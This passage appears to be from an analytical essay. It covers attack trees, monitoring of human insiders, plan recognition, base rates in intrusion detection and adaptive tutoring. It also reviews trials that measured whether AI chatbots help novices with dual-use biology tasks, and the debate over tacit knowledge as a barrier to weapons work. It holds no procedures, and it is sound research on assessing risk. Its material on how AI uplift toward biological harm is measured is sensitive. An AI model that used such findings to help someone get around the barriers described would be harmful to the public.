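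Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the difference is fundamental, because an attacker can react to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who avoids the top two because they are probably well defended, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, chooses the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. But if the attacker trusts the experts and carries out the attack they ranked first, their top prediction will come true even if the ranking was random.

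Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may also know things that the defender doesn't. An example adapted from Brown and Cox uses the same two doors. The room contains goods worth $1,000, and the owner has bought cameras that help the police recover stolen goods. If all the cameras cover the front door, the owner loses $100 after a break-in there and $1,000 after one at the back. If they cover both doors, the owner loses $200 either way. The front door still gives way 60 per cent of the time and the back door 30 per cent, but the burglar may be able to find out in advance whether a door will open.

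| What the burglar can check | Expected loss, cameras on the front | Expected loss, cameras on both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither door | $60 | $120 |
| The front door | $180 | $144 |
| Both doors, preferring the back if both will open | $342 | $144 |

The owner should put all the cameras at the front if the burglar can't check anything, because he will try that door. Covering both doors is better if the burglar finds that the front won't open, since he then tries the back. The owner knows the same things about the doors in every row. When the attacker's knowledge is uncertain, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. That option is covering both doors, which costs the owner an extra $60 if the burglar turns out to know nothing.

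They also conclude that the owner's risk is lowest when the burglar can check both doors, since the burglar then stays away if neither will open. Their numbers don't support this. A burglar who checks both doors gets in 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one who checks nothing.

Past attacks can mislead an analyst too. Here are the figures from another of their invented examples, with the two types of attack turned into the doors of a different building:

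| Successful break-ins | Front door | Back door |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled burglars | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled burglars | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All burglars | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The back door is easier for both groups, and looks safe in the bottom row only because most of the people who tried it were unskilled. An owner who has only that row will strengthen the front door. If the new lock sends skilled burglars to the back, more break-ins will succeed. An owner who had recorded the burglars' skill would have seen this, so the example supports better records as much as it counts against event trees.

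Brown and Cox go too far when they dismiss expert judgement. They cite research on political forecasting as evidence that experts predict the actions of other countries and leaders slightly worse than random guessing. The National Research Council's alternatives also need experts, to judge what attackers want and what they can do. A decision tree based on the wrong goal will give a high probability to the wrong attack.

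### Going round a missing step

The same problem affects an observer who measures someone's progress along one route. Suppose that in May Nora has the boathouse key and can rig and launch the dinghy, but can't steer, so she is one leaf short. Her father then hides the key. She is now two leaves short by that route, and he may feel relieved, but hiding the key also gives her a reason to ask the neighbour for a lift. An observer watching only the dinghy route would miss that the other route has become more likely. Counting the fewest missing leaves across the whole tree wouldn't reveal the change either, because the count is one both before and after.

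Nora could also avoid doing a step herself. If she brings a friend who can steer, she can make the trip without learning how. The leaf "Nora can steer" is too narrow, and "someone in the boat can steer" would be better. The same applies when a person hires help, buys a finished part, or asks an AI system to do a step instead of explaining it.

A missing prerequisite can still be an obstacle, because people don't always know their alternatives, as DHS argued about terrorists. Nora may also be too shy to ask the neighbour. How reassured her father can be by a missing leaf depends on how many ways around it she knows of and is willing to use.

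The National Research Council's committee recommended merging some of the 17 stages, but it also briefly considered using them for something closer to tracking. It noted that the detailed stages might match the steps that the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center consider when they evaluate an attack. Analysts can often link such steps to particular technical capabilities, and so to intelligence about what has already happened. The committee had received no briefing on this use. Analysts would not have to guess the probability of an attacker's choices, but an analyst who followed only one path would still miss an attacker's switch to another.

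A missing requirement is most informative when every route needs it. Both of Nora's routes cross open water in a small boat, so on a stormy day her father doesn't need to worry about either the dinghy or the lift. This holds only until the sandbar appears and gives her a route that doesn't need a boat.

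## Attack trees that monitor insiders

Nora's father wants to follow one person's progress through a tree and step in before she reaches the top. In 2005, Ray and Poolsapassit, two computer scientists at Colorado State University, proposed doing the same with the users of a computer network in *Using Attack Trees to Identify Malicious Attacks from Authorized Insiders*. They were concerned with insiders, who can damage a system using only operations they are allowed to perform. Intrusion detection systems mostly didn't report such operations, because administrators would have received more reports than they could handle, so the alarm came only after something had gone wrong. Ray and Poolsapassit's proposal appears to be the closest published precedent for measuring one agent's coverage of a tree.

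### Cutting the tree down to one user

The method builds on an earlier system in which users declared, before logging in, what they intended to do and which files, programs or printers they would use. That system raised an alarm when a user's actions differed too much from the declaration. Ray and Poolsapassit noticed that a user could keep to the declaration and still carry out an attack.

They start with a tree of every attack on the network, which assumes somebody can list them all. They consider this reasonable for known attacks, because programs that scan networks for weaknesses already produce such lists. One algorithm then removes each step that needs an operation missing from the user's declaration, and a second removes the subgoals this makes unreachable. If nothing is left, the user cannot carry out any attack in the tree using only the declared operations.

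Suppose a company keeps its safe in the manager's office, and an assistant's duties are to tidy the desk and sit in on the manager's calls. The assistant might find the combination written down or overhear it, so the assistant's attack tree keeps those branches and drops the ones for picking, cutting, bribery, threats and bad installation. An assistant could still bring a cutting torch from home, and the earlier system, which looks for departures from the declaration, would have to catch that. Ray and Poolsapassit leave out attacks that rely on resources outside the computer system, which they call considerably harder to detect.

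Each user gets a separate tree. Suppose Nora has the boathouse key and can rig the dinghy, and a boy across the lake can launch and steer one. A shared tree would show the dinghy branch as complete, although neither child could sail to the island alone. An administrator who suspects that users are working together can also keep a shared tree.

### Four-fifths of the way into a safe

Ray and Poolsapassit count the lines between nodes as steps, each of which costs one unit of effort. Leaves are starting conditions, such as a weakness in a program. The fewest steps needed to reach a node, m, follow from three rules:

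- Leaf: m = 0
- OR node: the smallest m among its children, plus 1
- AND node: the sum of its children's m, plus the number of children

A second number, n, counts the steps the user has already taken. It is computed like m, except that a node adds its own steps only once the user has reached it. The ratio n/m at the top of the tree measures the user's progress. In the paper's example, a user who has reached two of the lower subgoals has taken 3 of 10 steps.

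The paper defines m as fixed, but its algorithm takes m from the route along which the user has progressed furthest. Under the fixed definition, m is 1 for Schneier's safe because a burglar can cut it open in one step, so someone who took four steps towards overhearing the combination would score 400 per cent. The table therefore follows the algorithm and takes m from the route each burglar took. Eavesdropping takes five steps, two to reach the eavesdropping node and one each to get the combination from the owner, learn the combination and open the safe.

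| What the burglar has done | n | m | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listened in, but the owner hasn't said the combination | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Found the combination written down | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Bribed the owner for the combination | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Overheard the combination | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The last three burglars know the same combination and only need to dial it, yet their scores range from 50 to 80 per cent. The score depends on how many nodes the analyst drew on each path, just as Nora's coverage depended on how finely her father divided steering. The first burglar has done half the work of eavesdropping but scores nothing, because an AND node adds no steps until it is complete. A burglar standing beside the safe with a cutting torch also scores nothing.

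Ray and Poolsapassit call the ratio the probability that the attack will succeed, but it is only a count of steps. They don't say how high it must be to raise an alarm. They say only that the administrator should act when the probability is "sufficiently strong", which depends on the risks the administrator perceives. The administrator then logs more activity, saves copies of the system more often, moves essential services to safer parts of the network and prepares to contain an attack. These measures continue until an intrusion detection system confirms an attack or the warning signs stop.

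By design, the method ignores the order of operations, because waiting for the right order could delay the warning. A monitor of this kind would therefore have flagged Eva's loan as a bank robbery. The ratio also never falls, so a user's score stays the same even if an administrator repairs the weakness the user was exploiting. Ray and Poolsapassit acknowledged this shortcoming and were trying to fix it.

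The researchers proved that the two algorithms keep the right parts of the tree, but they had not tested whether the alarm would catch anyone. They planned to build a prototype and run simulations once they had solved the problem of scores that never fall. Some later work on insiders uses attack trees after an attack instead. Ibrahim, Rehwald and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Model Extraction from Attack Trees to Attribute Malicious Insiders Attacks*, argue that prevention is likely to fail against people who need their access to do their jobs, and use the trees to work out who caused a violation.

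### Probabilities instead of counts

A count treats every step as equally hard and can't express uncertainty about what has happened. In 2012 the same two researchers and a colleague replaced it with probabilities in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray). They give each step a chance of success, so an attacker who meets all the conditions for a step may still fail at it. They combine these probabilities at AND and OR nodes as in a fault tree. When an administrator observes an event, they use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both earlier and later steps.

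Their smallest example has four nodes, which could equally describe a safe. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a burglar is after it. Such a burglar gets hold of a cutting torch 85 per cent of the time and learns the combination 70 per cent of the time. The torch opens the safe in 65 per cent of attempts and the combination always does. The owner's beliefs then change as follows:

| | No evidence yet | The torch has gone | The safe is open |
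|---|---|---|---|
| A burglar is after the safe | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The burglar has the torch | 60% | 100% | 88% |
| The burglar has the combination | 49% | 70% | 81% |
| The burglar has opened, or will open, the safe | 61% | 90% | 100% |

The missing torch makes it more likely that the safe will be opened later, and the open safe makes it more likely that the burglar had already learned the combination, but a count of steps supports neither inference.

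Poolsappasit and colleagues also give a shortcut for combining several observations, which treats them as independent, though observations of the same attack rarely are. If the owner learns that a stranger has both the torch and the combination, the shortcut gives a 143 per cent chance of a burglar. The exact calculation gives 100 per cent, but the computation required can double with every condition added to the graph. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues later proposed more efficient exact methods in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*.

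The input numbers are still weak. The administrator sets the starting probability from personal belief. The chances for each step come from a public scoring system that rates how easy a software weakness is to exploit, not how often attackers succeed. The administrator can partly account for missing branches by giving a node a small chance of being reached even when none of its listed conditions hold. For Nora's father, this would be a few per cent for reaching the island by some way he hasn't thought of. But he might set the figure too low, as people did when they judged the pruned car trees.

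Poolsappasit and colleagues tried the method on one test network of eight machines, with invented costs and two hypothetical incidents. Accounting for the incidents changed an expected gain of 622 units to an expected loss of 398, so the calculation does respond to evidence. However, they didn't compare its probabilities with what real attackers did.

### Working out what someone is trying to do

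Both methods follow a person towards a goal that the analyst has chosen. Plan recognition, a branch of AI research, instead starts from the person's actions and infers which goal best explains them. Goldman, Geib and Miller, in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, based a theory of it on how people carry out plans. In their model, a person picks one or more goals and a plan for each. At any moment a few actions are available because their prerequisites are done. The person does one of these, and others become available.

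Geib and Goldman turned this into a program called PHATT, which they described most fully in 2009. Maraist, Geib and Goldman, in *On plan recognition and parsing*, summarise how it works. The program has a library of plans, which divide goals into steps much as attack trees do. It lists every explanation of the observed actions, where an explanation is a set of goals with a plan for each. It then gives each explanation a weight and calculates

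P(goal, given the observations) = weight of the explanations that include the goal / weight of all explanations.

The weight is the product of how common the goals are, how likely the person was to choose those plans, and, for each observed action, one divided by the number of actions available at the time.

Suppose Nora takes the boathouse key on a Saturday morning, and her father can think of two reasons. She may want to practise rigging on the grass, in which case she would fetch the key and then rig the sail. Or she may be going to the island, in which case she would fetch the key, then rig the sail and pack a lunch in either order, and then launch the boat. Based on past Saturdays, he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she is practising and a 10 per cent chance that she is going to the island.

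He then sees her rig the sail. If she was practising, this was the only thing left to do, so that explanation keeps its weight of 0.9. If she was going to the island, she might have packed lunch first, so that explanation has a weight of 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. The chance that she is going to the island is now 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5 per cent. She has gone from no steps to two along the dinghy route, while the chance that she means to use it has halved. If she next packs a lunch, that chance rises to 100 per cent, although sailing the dinghy doesn't require lunch.

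A step that reveals a goal can therefore be more informative than a step that the goal requires. But the 100 per cent is reliable only if the library includes the plan Nora is following. If she is packing for a picnic in the garden, and her father has no plan for picnics, he will wrongly conclude that she is leaving for the island. The model also assumes that people choose their goals before they start, so it doesn't cover a child who takes out the dinghy to practise, notices how calm the lake is, and only then decides to go to the island.

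Hostile people hide what they do. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, infer hidden actions in two ways:

- From later actions. If Nora's father sees her launching the dinghy, she must already have had the key, whether or not he saw her take it.
- From effects. If the hook is empty, somebody has taken the key.

The program fills the gaps in the record with every combination of hidden actions that fits the observations. In one computer-security example, two observations and at most three hidden actions left nine possible sequences, and two of the attacker's possible goals remained equally likely.

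The program needs a limit on the number of hidden actions, or the list would have no end. But if Nora's father has seen one step and assumes that she hid at most one other, he will rule out a trip that took three steps. Geib and Goldman suggest raising the limit in stages or giving each number of hidden actions a probability. They also assume that every report is true and in the right order, but accept that anyone observing hostile people would have to question this. Nora could mislead her father, for example, by hanging a different key on the hook. Like the two attack-tree methods, the 2001 program ran on constructed examples, not records of real attackers.

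### One hostile user in 100,000

In the safe example, a missing torch proved that there was a burglar, because the model contained no innocent reason for it to be missing. Suppose the torch has a 1 per cent chance of being missing when there is no burglar, perhaps because a colleague borrowed it. If the owner starts from a 70 per cent chance of a burglar, a missing torch still raises it to more than 99 per cent. But if only one safe in 100,000 has a burglar after it, the chance is still below 0.1 per cent after the torch goes missing.

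People tend to forget the base rate, which is the share of cases that are dangerous before anyone looks at the evidence. Axelsson applied this point to computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He began with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

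Suppose a service has ten million users, of whom one in 100,000 is hostile. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the hostile users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| | Hostile | Not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 flagged users are hostile, or about one in 1,000. With h for "hostile" and f for "flagged", Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

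P(h | f) = P(h) P(f | h) / [P(h) P(f | h) + P(not h) P(f | not h)].

Catching more hostile users would barely raise the share of flagged users who are hostile. Even if the monitor caught all of them, that share would still be about one in 1,000. Wrongly flagging one innocent user in 10,000, instead of one in 100, would raise it to about one in 11. For half the flagged users to be hostile, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 100,000.

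Axelsson reached a similar requirement for a small computer installation. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would have to raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events for about two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real. When he compared this requirement with published tests, a few detectors came close, but he estimated that between one in 10 and one in 1,000 alarms from several others would be real. Those detectors are now more than 25 years old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the calculation still applies.

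He also considered how people respond to false alarms. There were no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

Ray and Poolsapassit wrote that false alarm rates do not apply to their method, because it gives early warnings instead of reporting attacks. This isn't convincing, because an administrator who acts on the warnings can count how many came to nothing. Their choice of response is a better defence, since an alarm level makes sense only together with the action it triggers. In the table above, a flagged user is about 100 times as likely to be hostile as an average user, which may well justify keeping more detailed logs but not closing an account or calling the police.

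Another answer is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the base-rate argument to users instead of log records. Acting on every signal takes a lot of work, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them. Repeated signals can be strong evidence if the monitor's errors are independent. In that case, if the monitor checked each user three times, about 97 hostile users and 10 innocent ones would be flagged every time. But an innocent user who is flagged once often has a lasting reason, such as a job that involves unusual operations, and will be flagged again for the same reason. The errors then have a common cause, as with the three identical pumps, so multiplying their probabilities is misleading.

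### What a learner knows

All these monitors track what people do. Teachers instead need to find out what a student knows, and can do so by asking questions. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) describe a theory of how to assess that knowledge, which they began to develop in 1985. The theory is the basis of ALEKS, a tutoring program that millions of students have used.

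The theory divides a subject into items, each of which is a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation. A student's knowledge state is the set of items the student has mastered. Most sets are not possible states, because some items depend on others. In one example, ten items from beginning algebra could form 1,024 sets, but only 34 are states.

The dependencies have the same structure as an attack tree. In the ten-item example, a student who can graph a line from its equation has also mastered

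- plotting points, adding integers, multiplying decimals and finding equivalent fractions, and
- either graphing integer functions, or both dividing expressions with exponents and multiplying two binomials.

The first group sits under an AND node. The second is an OR node with another AND node as one of its branches. Doignon and Falmagne also require that students can learn items one at a time, and that knowing more never prevents a student from learning something new. The second condition resembles how plain attack trees work, since an extra step never makes an attack fail.

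They developed the theory because they were dissatisfied with test scores. A score on the SAT, the American college admission test, puts each student into one of a few dozen categories. Suppose two students have each mastered five of the ten algebra items, so both score 50 per cent. Both know integer addition, decimals and equivalent fractions. The first can also plot points and graph integer functions, and is ready to learn any of three new items. The second can also divide expressions with exponents and multiply binomials, but is ready to learn only one new item, plotting points. Their scores don't show which items they have mastered or which they are ready to learn. A coverage percentage for Nora has the same limitation.

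The program can't see a knowledge state directly and has to infer it from answers. A student who has mastered an item may make a careless slip, and one who hasn't may guess correctly. If β is the chance of a slip on an item and η the chance of a lucky guess, then

P(correct answer) = 1 − β if the student has mastered the item, and η if not.

*Exploration Space Theory* (2026), which adapts the theory to recommending places, explains that Bayes' rule turns answers into estimates of the student's state, using separate error rates for each item. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Nora can multiply decimals. Suppose also that the chance of a wrong answer if she can (β) is 10 per cent, and the chance of a correct answer if she can't (η) is 20 per cent. One correct answer raises the teacher's estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82 per cent, and a second raises it to 95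 per cent. A wrong first answer would lower it to 11 per cent.

Other tutoring research uses later answers to interpret a mistake. One model described in *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis* (2025) treats a wrong answer as more likely to be a slip if the student seemed to know the skill beforehand and gets the next two questions right.

The dependencies greatly reduce the number of questions the program has to ask. If Nora graphs a line correctly, she has probably also mastered plotting points and adding integers, so the program doesn't need to test them separately. The full algebra course has about 650 items and many millions of possible states, but 25 to 35 questions are enough to assess a student.

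Unlike the monitors, this method has had a large practical test. Doignon and Falmagne, who invented the theory, report from hundreds of thousands of ALEKS assessments that students succeed about 93 per cent of the time in learning an item the program has judged them ready for. The figure covers school and college subjects, and nobody has a comparable one for the attack-tree alarm.

The method relies on conditions that usually hold in tutoring. The program can ask any question at any time, and students have a reason to answer as well as they can because they want to be taught at the right level. The slip rate β accounts for careless errors but not deliberate wrong answers. The items are problems whose answers demonstrate the skill, whereas a written answer about steering a dinghy doesn't show that the writer can steer one. Working out which states are possible also takes a great deal of effort,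 and Doignon and Falmagne rely on huge collections of past students' answers for this.

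## Trials of novices working with AI

A person might have an AI system's instructions for every leaf under an AND node and still fail because they can't carry out the instructions or because one instruction is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving some people AI and others only the internet, and comparing what each group manages to do.

Early studies covered only the written stage. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the first few in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. In one, students with no scientific training used chatbots to gather information about dangerous biology, but the study had no comparison group using a search engine, so it couldn't measure uplift. RAND then ran a comparison with 45 people and OpenAI ran one with 100. Neither found a statistically significant difference between its groups. Peppin and colleagues noted that finding information is usually an early step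 in a long chain, and they knew of no experiment that connected it to the later steps.

AI systems then improved quickly on written tests. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own biological specialties. Nobody knew whether such a model would let a beginner do laboratory work that they couldn't do without it.

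### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices working with AI, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had search engines, online textbooks and videos, and one group of 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in.

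Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed a core sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio above 1.

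Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model after seeing the results. It combines all five tasks, so that estimates for tasks that few people finished also draw on data from the others, and it allows for differences in skill between people. The model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, or no effect, though the model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps. For the core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the AI group finished it slightly less often.

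These estimates also show why an analyst can't multiply uplift along a chain. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of finishing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate of 1.32. Two things probably explain most of the difference. People who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others, so the tasks aren't independent. And a task that many people can already do has little room for improvement: 55.3 per cent of the group without AI finished one of the core tasks, so even perfect help could have multiplied that rate by only 1.8. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent finished it. The dinghy example, where gains of 1.6 on each step became a gain of 6.6 overall, assumed that Nora's steps were independent.

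Fewer people finished the core sequence than Hong and colleagues had planned for, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The organisers' summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means fivefold, but the trial can't exclude a doubling.

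A large uplift in a trial would not raise the risk of harm by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The estimate is a judgement, but it makes sense that risk would rise less than uplift, because an attack also needs things that the trial supplied or left out, including a laboratory, materials and somebody who wants to do harm.

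### More steps, but no more finishers

Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and recorded how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them. A coverage measure would therefore have favoured the AI group, but the count of people who finished the core sequence did not.

For example, in a made-up trial with Nora's dinghy, 100 children have a chatbot, another 100 have only the internet, and each child has to complete the steps in order.

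| Children who complete the step | With a chatbot | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Get the key | 90 | 80 |
| Rig the sail | 70 | 60 |
| Launch the boat | 40 | 30 |
| Steer to the island | 5 | 6 |
| Average coverage | 51% | 44% |

The chatbot raises average coverage by seven percentage points, but one fewer child reaches the island. The fourth row gives the number of children who would arrive, though a parent concerned with how many might arrive next month, with more practice, could reasonably worry about the third.

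Hong and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, and that eight weeks may have been too short. That is plausible if the remaining steps only take time, but wrong if the same obstacle would have stopped most people. The trial can't distinguish these two cases because it ended before most participants had finished.

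The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. If they were, chance alone would almost never produce such a lead. But someone who fails an essential early step can't complete the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist, and the same participants are counted at every step. To account for this, Hong and colleagues estimated, for each task, how much more likely someone with AI was to reach a more advanced step. The probability that AI helped ranged from 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

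Participants who used AI more did not do better on the one task with enough successes to check, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Four times the odds on paper

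The results look very different when people only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and coding problems in biology to solve either with AI or with only the internet. There were eight sets of problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and usually did one coding task each, either with or without AI.

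Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are

odds = p / (1 − p),

so an accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18 per cent. This fits the rise that Zhang and colleagues report, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times as many correct answers. The distinction matters more when people start from a higher level. From 50 per cent, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81 per cent, a gain of only 1.6 times.

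| What people had to do | Without AI | With AI | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written and coding questions (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.4 |
| Finish one core laboratory task (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Finish all three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so model age doesn't explain the gap. But the studies differed in participants, questions and scoring, and nobody has tested the same novices both on paper and in the laboratory. The comparison supports the idea that written gains overstate practical ones, though it doesn't show by how much.

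Even with the gain on written tasks, novices were still wrong more than four times in five, and they often didn't know it. When people with AI said they were completely certain, they scored about 45 per cent on average, compared with about 35 per cent for people without it. A novice may therefore have only half of the attack-tree leaves they believe they have.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that the novices had become experts. Many novices were passing on the model's answers, and not always well. On two sets, the best model alone scored 49 and 61 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25 and 42 per cent. On a third, more open-ended set, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent, so novices with AI can also do better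 than the model.

Novices with AI did no better than those without it on one of the eight sets. The organisers had given all the participants the scientific article on which that set's problem was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the benefit of AI, because participants could read the article instead of searching for information. If they are right, part of the uplift on the other sets came from finding the right source, and someone who already has the source would gain less from AI. The evidence is weak, however, because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set.

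Written tests are also becoming less useful for tracking models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer show what newer models can do, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that remain.

### Wrong advice as well as lack of practice

Some readers took the laboratory result as proof that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, because the novices failed despite having all the information they could want. This reasoning holds only if the information was correct, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the trial's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks.

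For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices for the practical work, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those ready for the practical work was 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice, which beginners were poorly placed to notice.

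The 41 per cent is probably higher than what the others would have achieved with better advice, because people who arrived at a correct plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say nobody can know whether the rest would have failed for some other reason. But the reanalysis weakens the inference that participants failed because they lacked practice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and handle badly written questions better. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, a repeat of the trial with these models could find more uplift even if the participants were no more skilled in the laboratory.

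The recount shows that a record of leaves should track which answer a person went on to use. The first analysis counted a leaf as held because the right answer was among the things the person had asked for.

### The older dispute about tacit knowledge

People argued about whether information could replace practical experience long before chatbots existed. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to nuclear secrets could design a nuclear weapon. Three physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work used only public information, and by 1967 they had a design that experienced weapon designers considered credible.

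The experiment is good evidence that secrecy alone was a weak barrier, even then, but much weaker evidence that three people could have built a weapon. The physicists produced a design on paper and were not asked to obtain materials or make anything. They also had unusual help, because they could describe a test in writing and people at the laboratory would send back the result. A group working alone would have needed to run those tests itself. In attack-tree terms, the experiment showed that capable people could complete one large leaf, "has a design", while the other requirements of the AND node remained unmet.

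Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapon designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They concluded that designers rely on judgement, much of it unwritten, that they learn from older colleagues and from tests. If a generation stopped doing the work, the skill could fade, and later designers would have to reinvent part of it. Most countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States took longer than it had, although they knew it could be done.

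Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares past state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She stressed that much of the relevant skill belongs to teams. Secrecy, bad management and staff turnover can stop people from passing it on, so a programme with money and scientists may still produce little. Her cases are stronger evidence on this point than the Nth Country Experiment, because the people in them were trying to make something that worked. But there are only a few cases, and all predate current AI.

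Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey disputed this position in 2025, arguing that safety assessments wrongly assume that dangerous biological work requires skills that words can't convey. They pointed to people without formal training who had completed difficult technical projects, and argued that much of the supposedly tacit knowledge can be written down, in which case an AI system can explain it. Their examples show that untrained people sometimes succeed, but not how often, because people who tried and gave up rarely leave a record.

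Part of the disagreement disappears once "tacit knowledge" stops being a single leaf. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate three kinds, which also apply to sailing:

- Knowledge that someone could write down but usually hasn't. A neighbour may know that the wind drops behind Nora's island.
- Bodily skill, such as feeling through the tiller that the boat is about to turn.
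- Knowledge that belongs to a group, such as two sailors changing sides without speaking.

An AI system could supply much of the first kind if someone has written it down or the model can work it out, but it can only describe the second. Jia and colleagues add that some skills take longer to learn than others. They think a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, critics who treat all of this as one barrier overstate the difficulty of the easy parts.

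Their evidence for the easy end is the number of people who have learned it. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter one international biology competition. But most of these people presumably had teachers who could see and correct their mistakes, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people could teach themselves.

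In the laboratory trial, more than half of the group without AI managed on their own a core task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Almost no one completed the whole sequence of tasks. Lack of basic skill therefore seems to be a weaker barrier than many people assumed, at least for a single task, but the trial doesn't support the inference that people who can learn each skill can also finish the whole job.

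The results may even overstate what the participants who finished could do. They did the core tasks as separate exercises, some of which Hong and colleagues had simplified, and never had to combine them into one continuous piece of work. In an attack tree, succeeding at three such exercises is closer to completing three leaves than to reaching the node above them.

### Scoring a plan part by part

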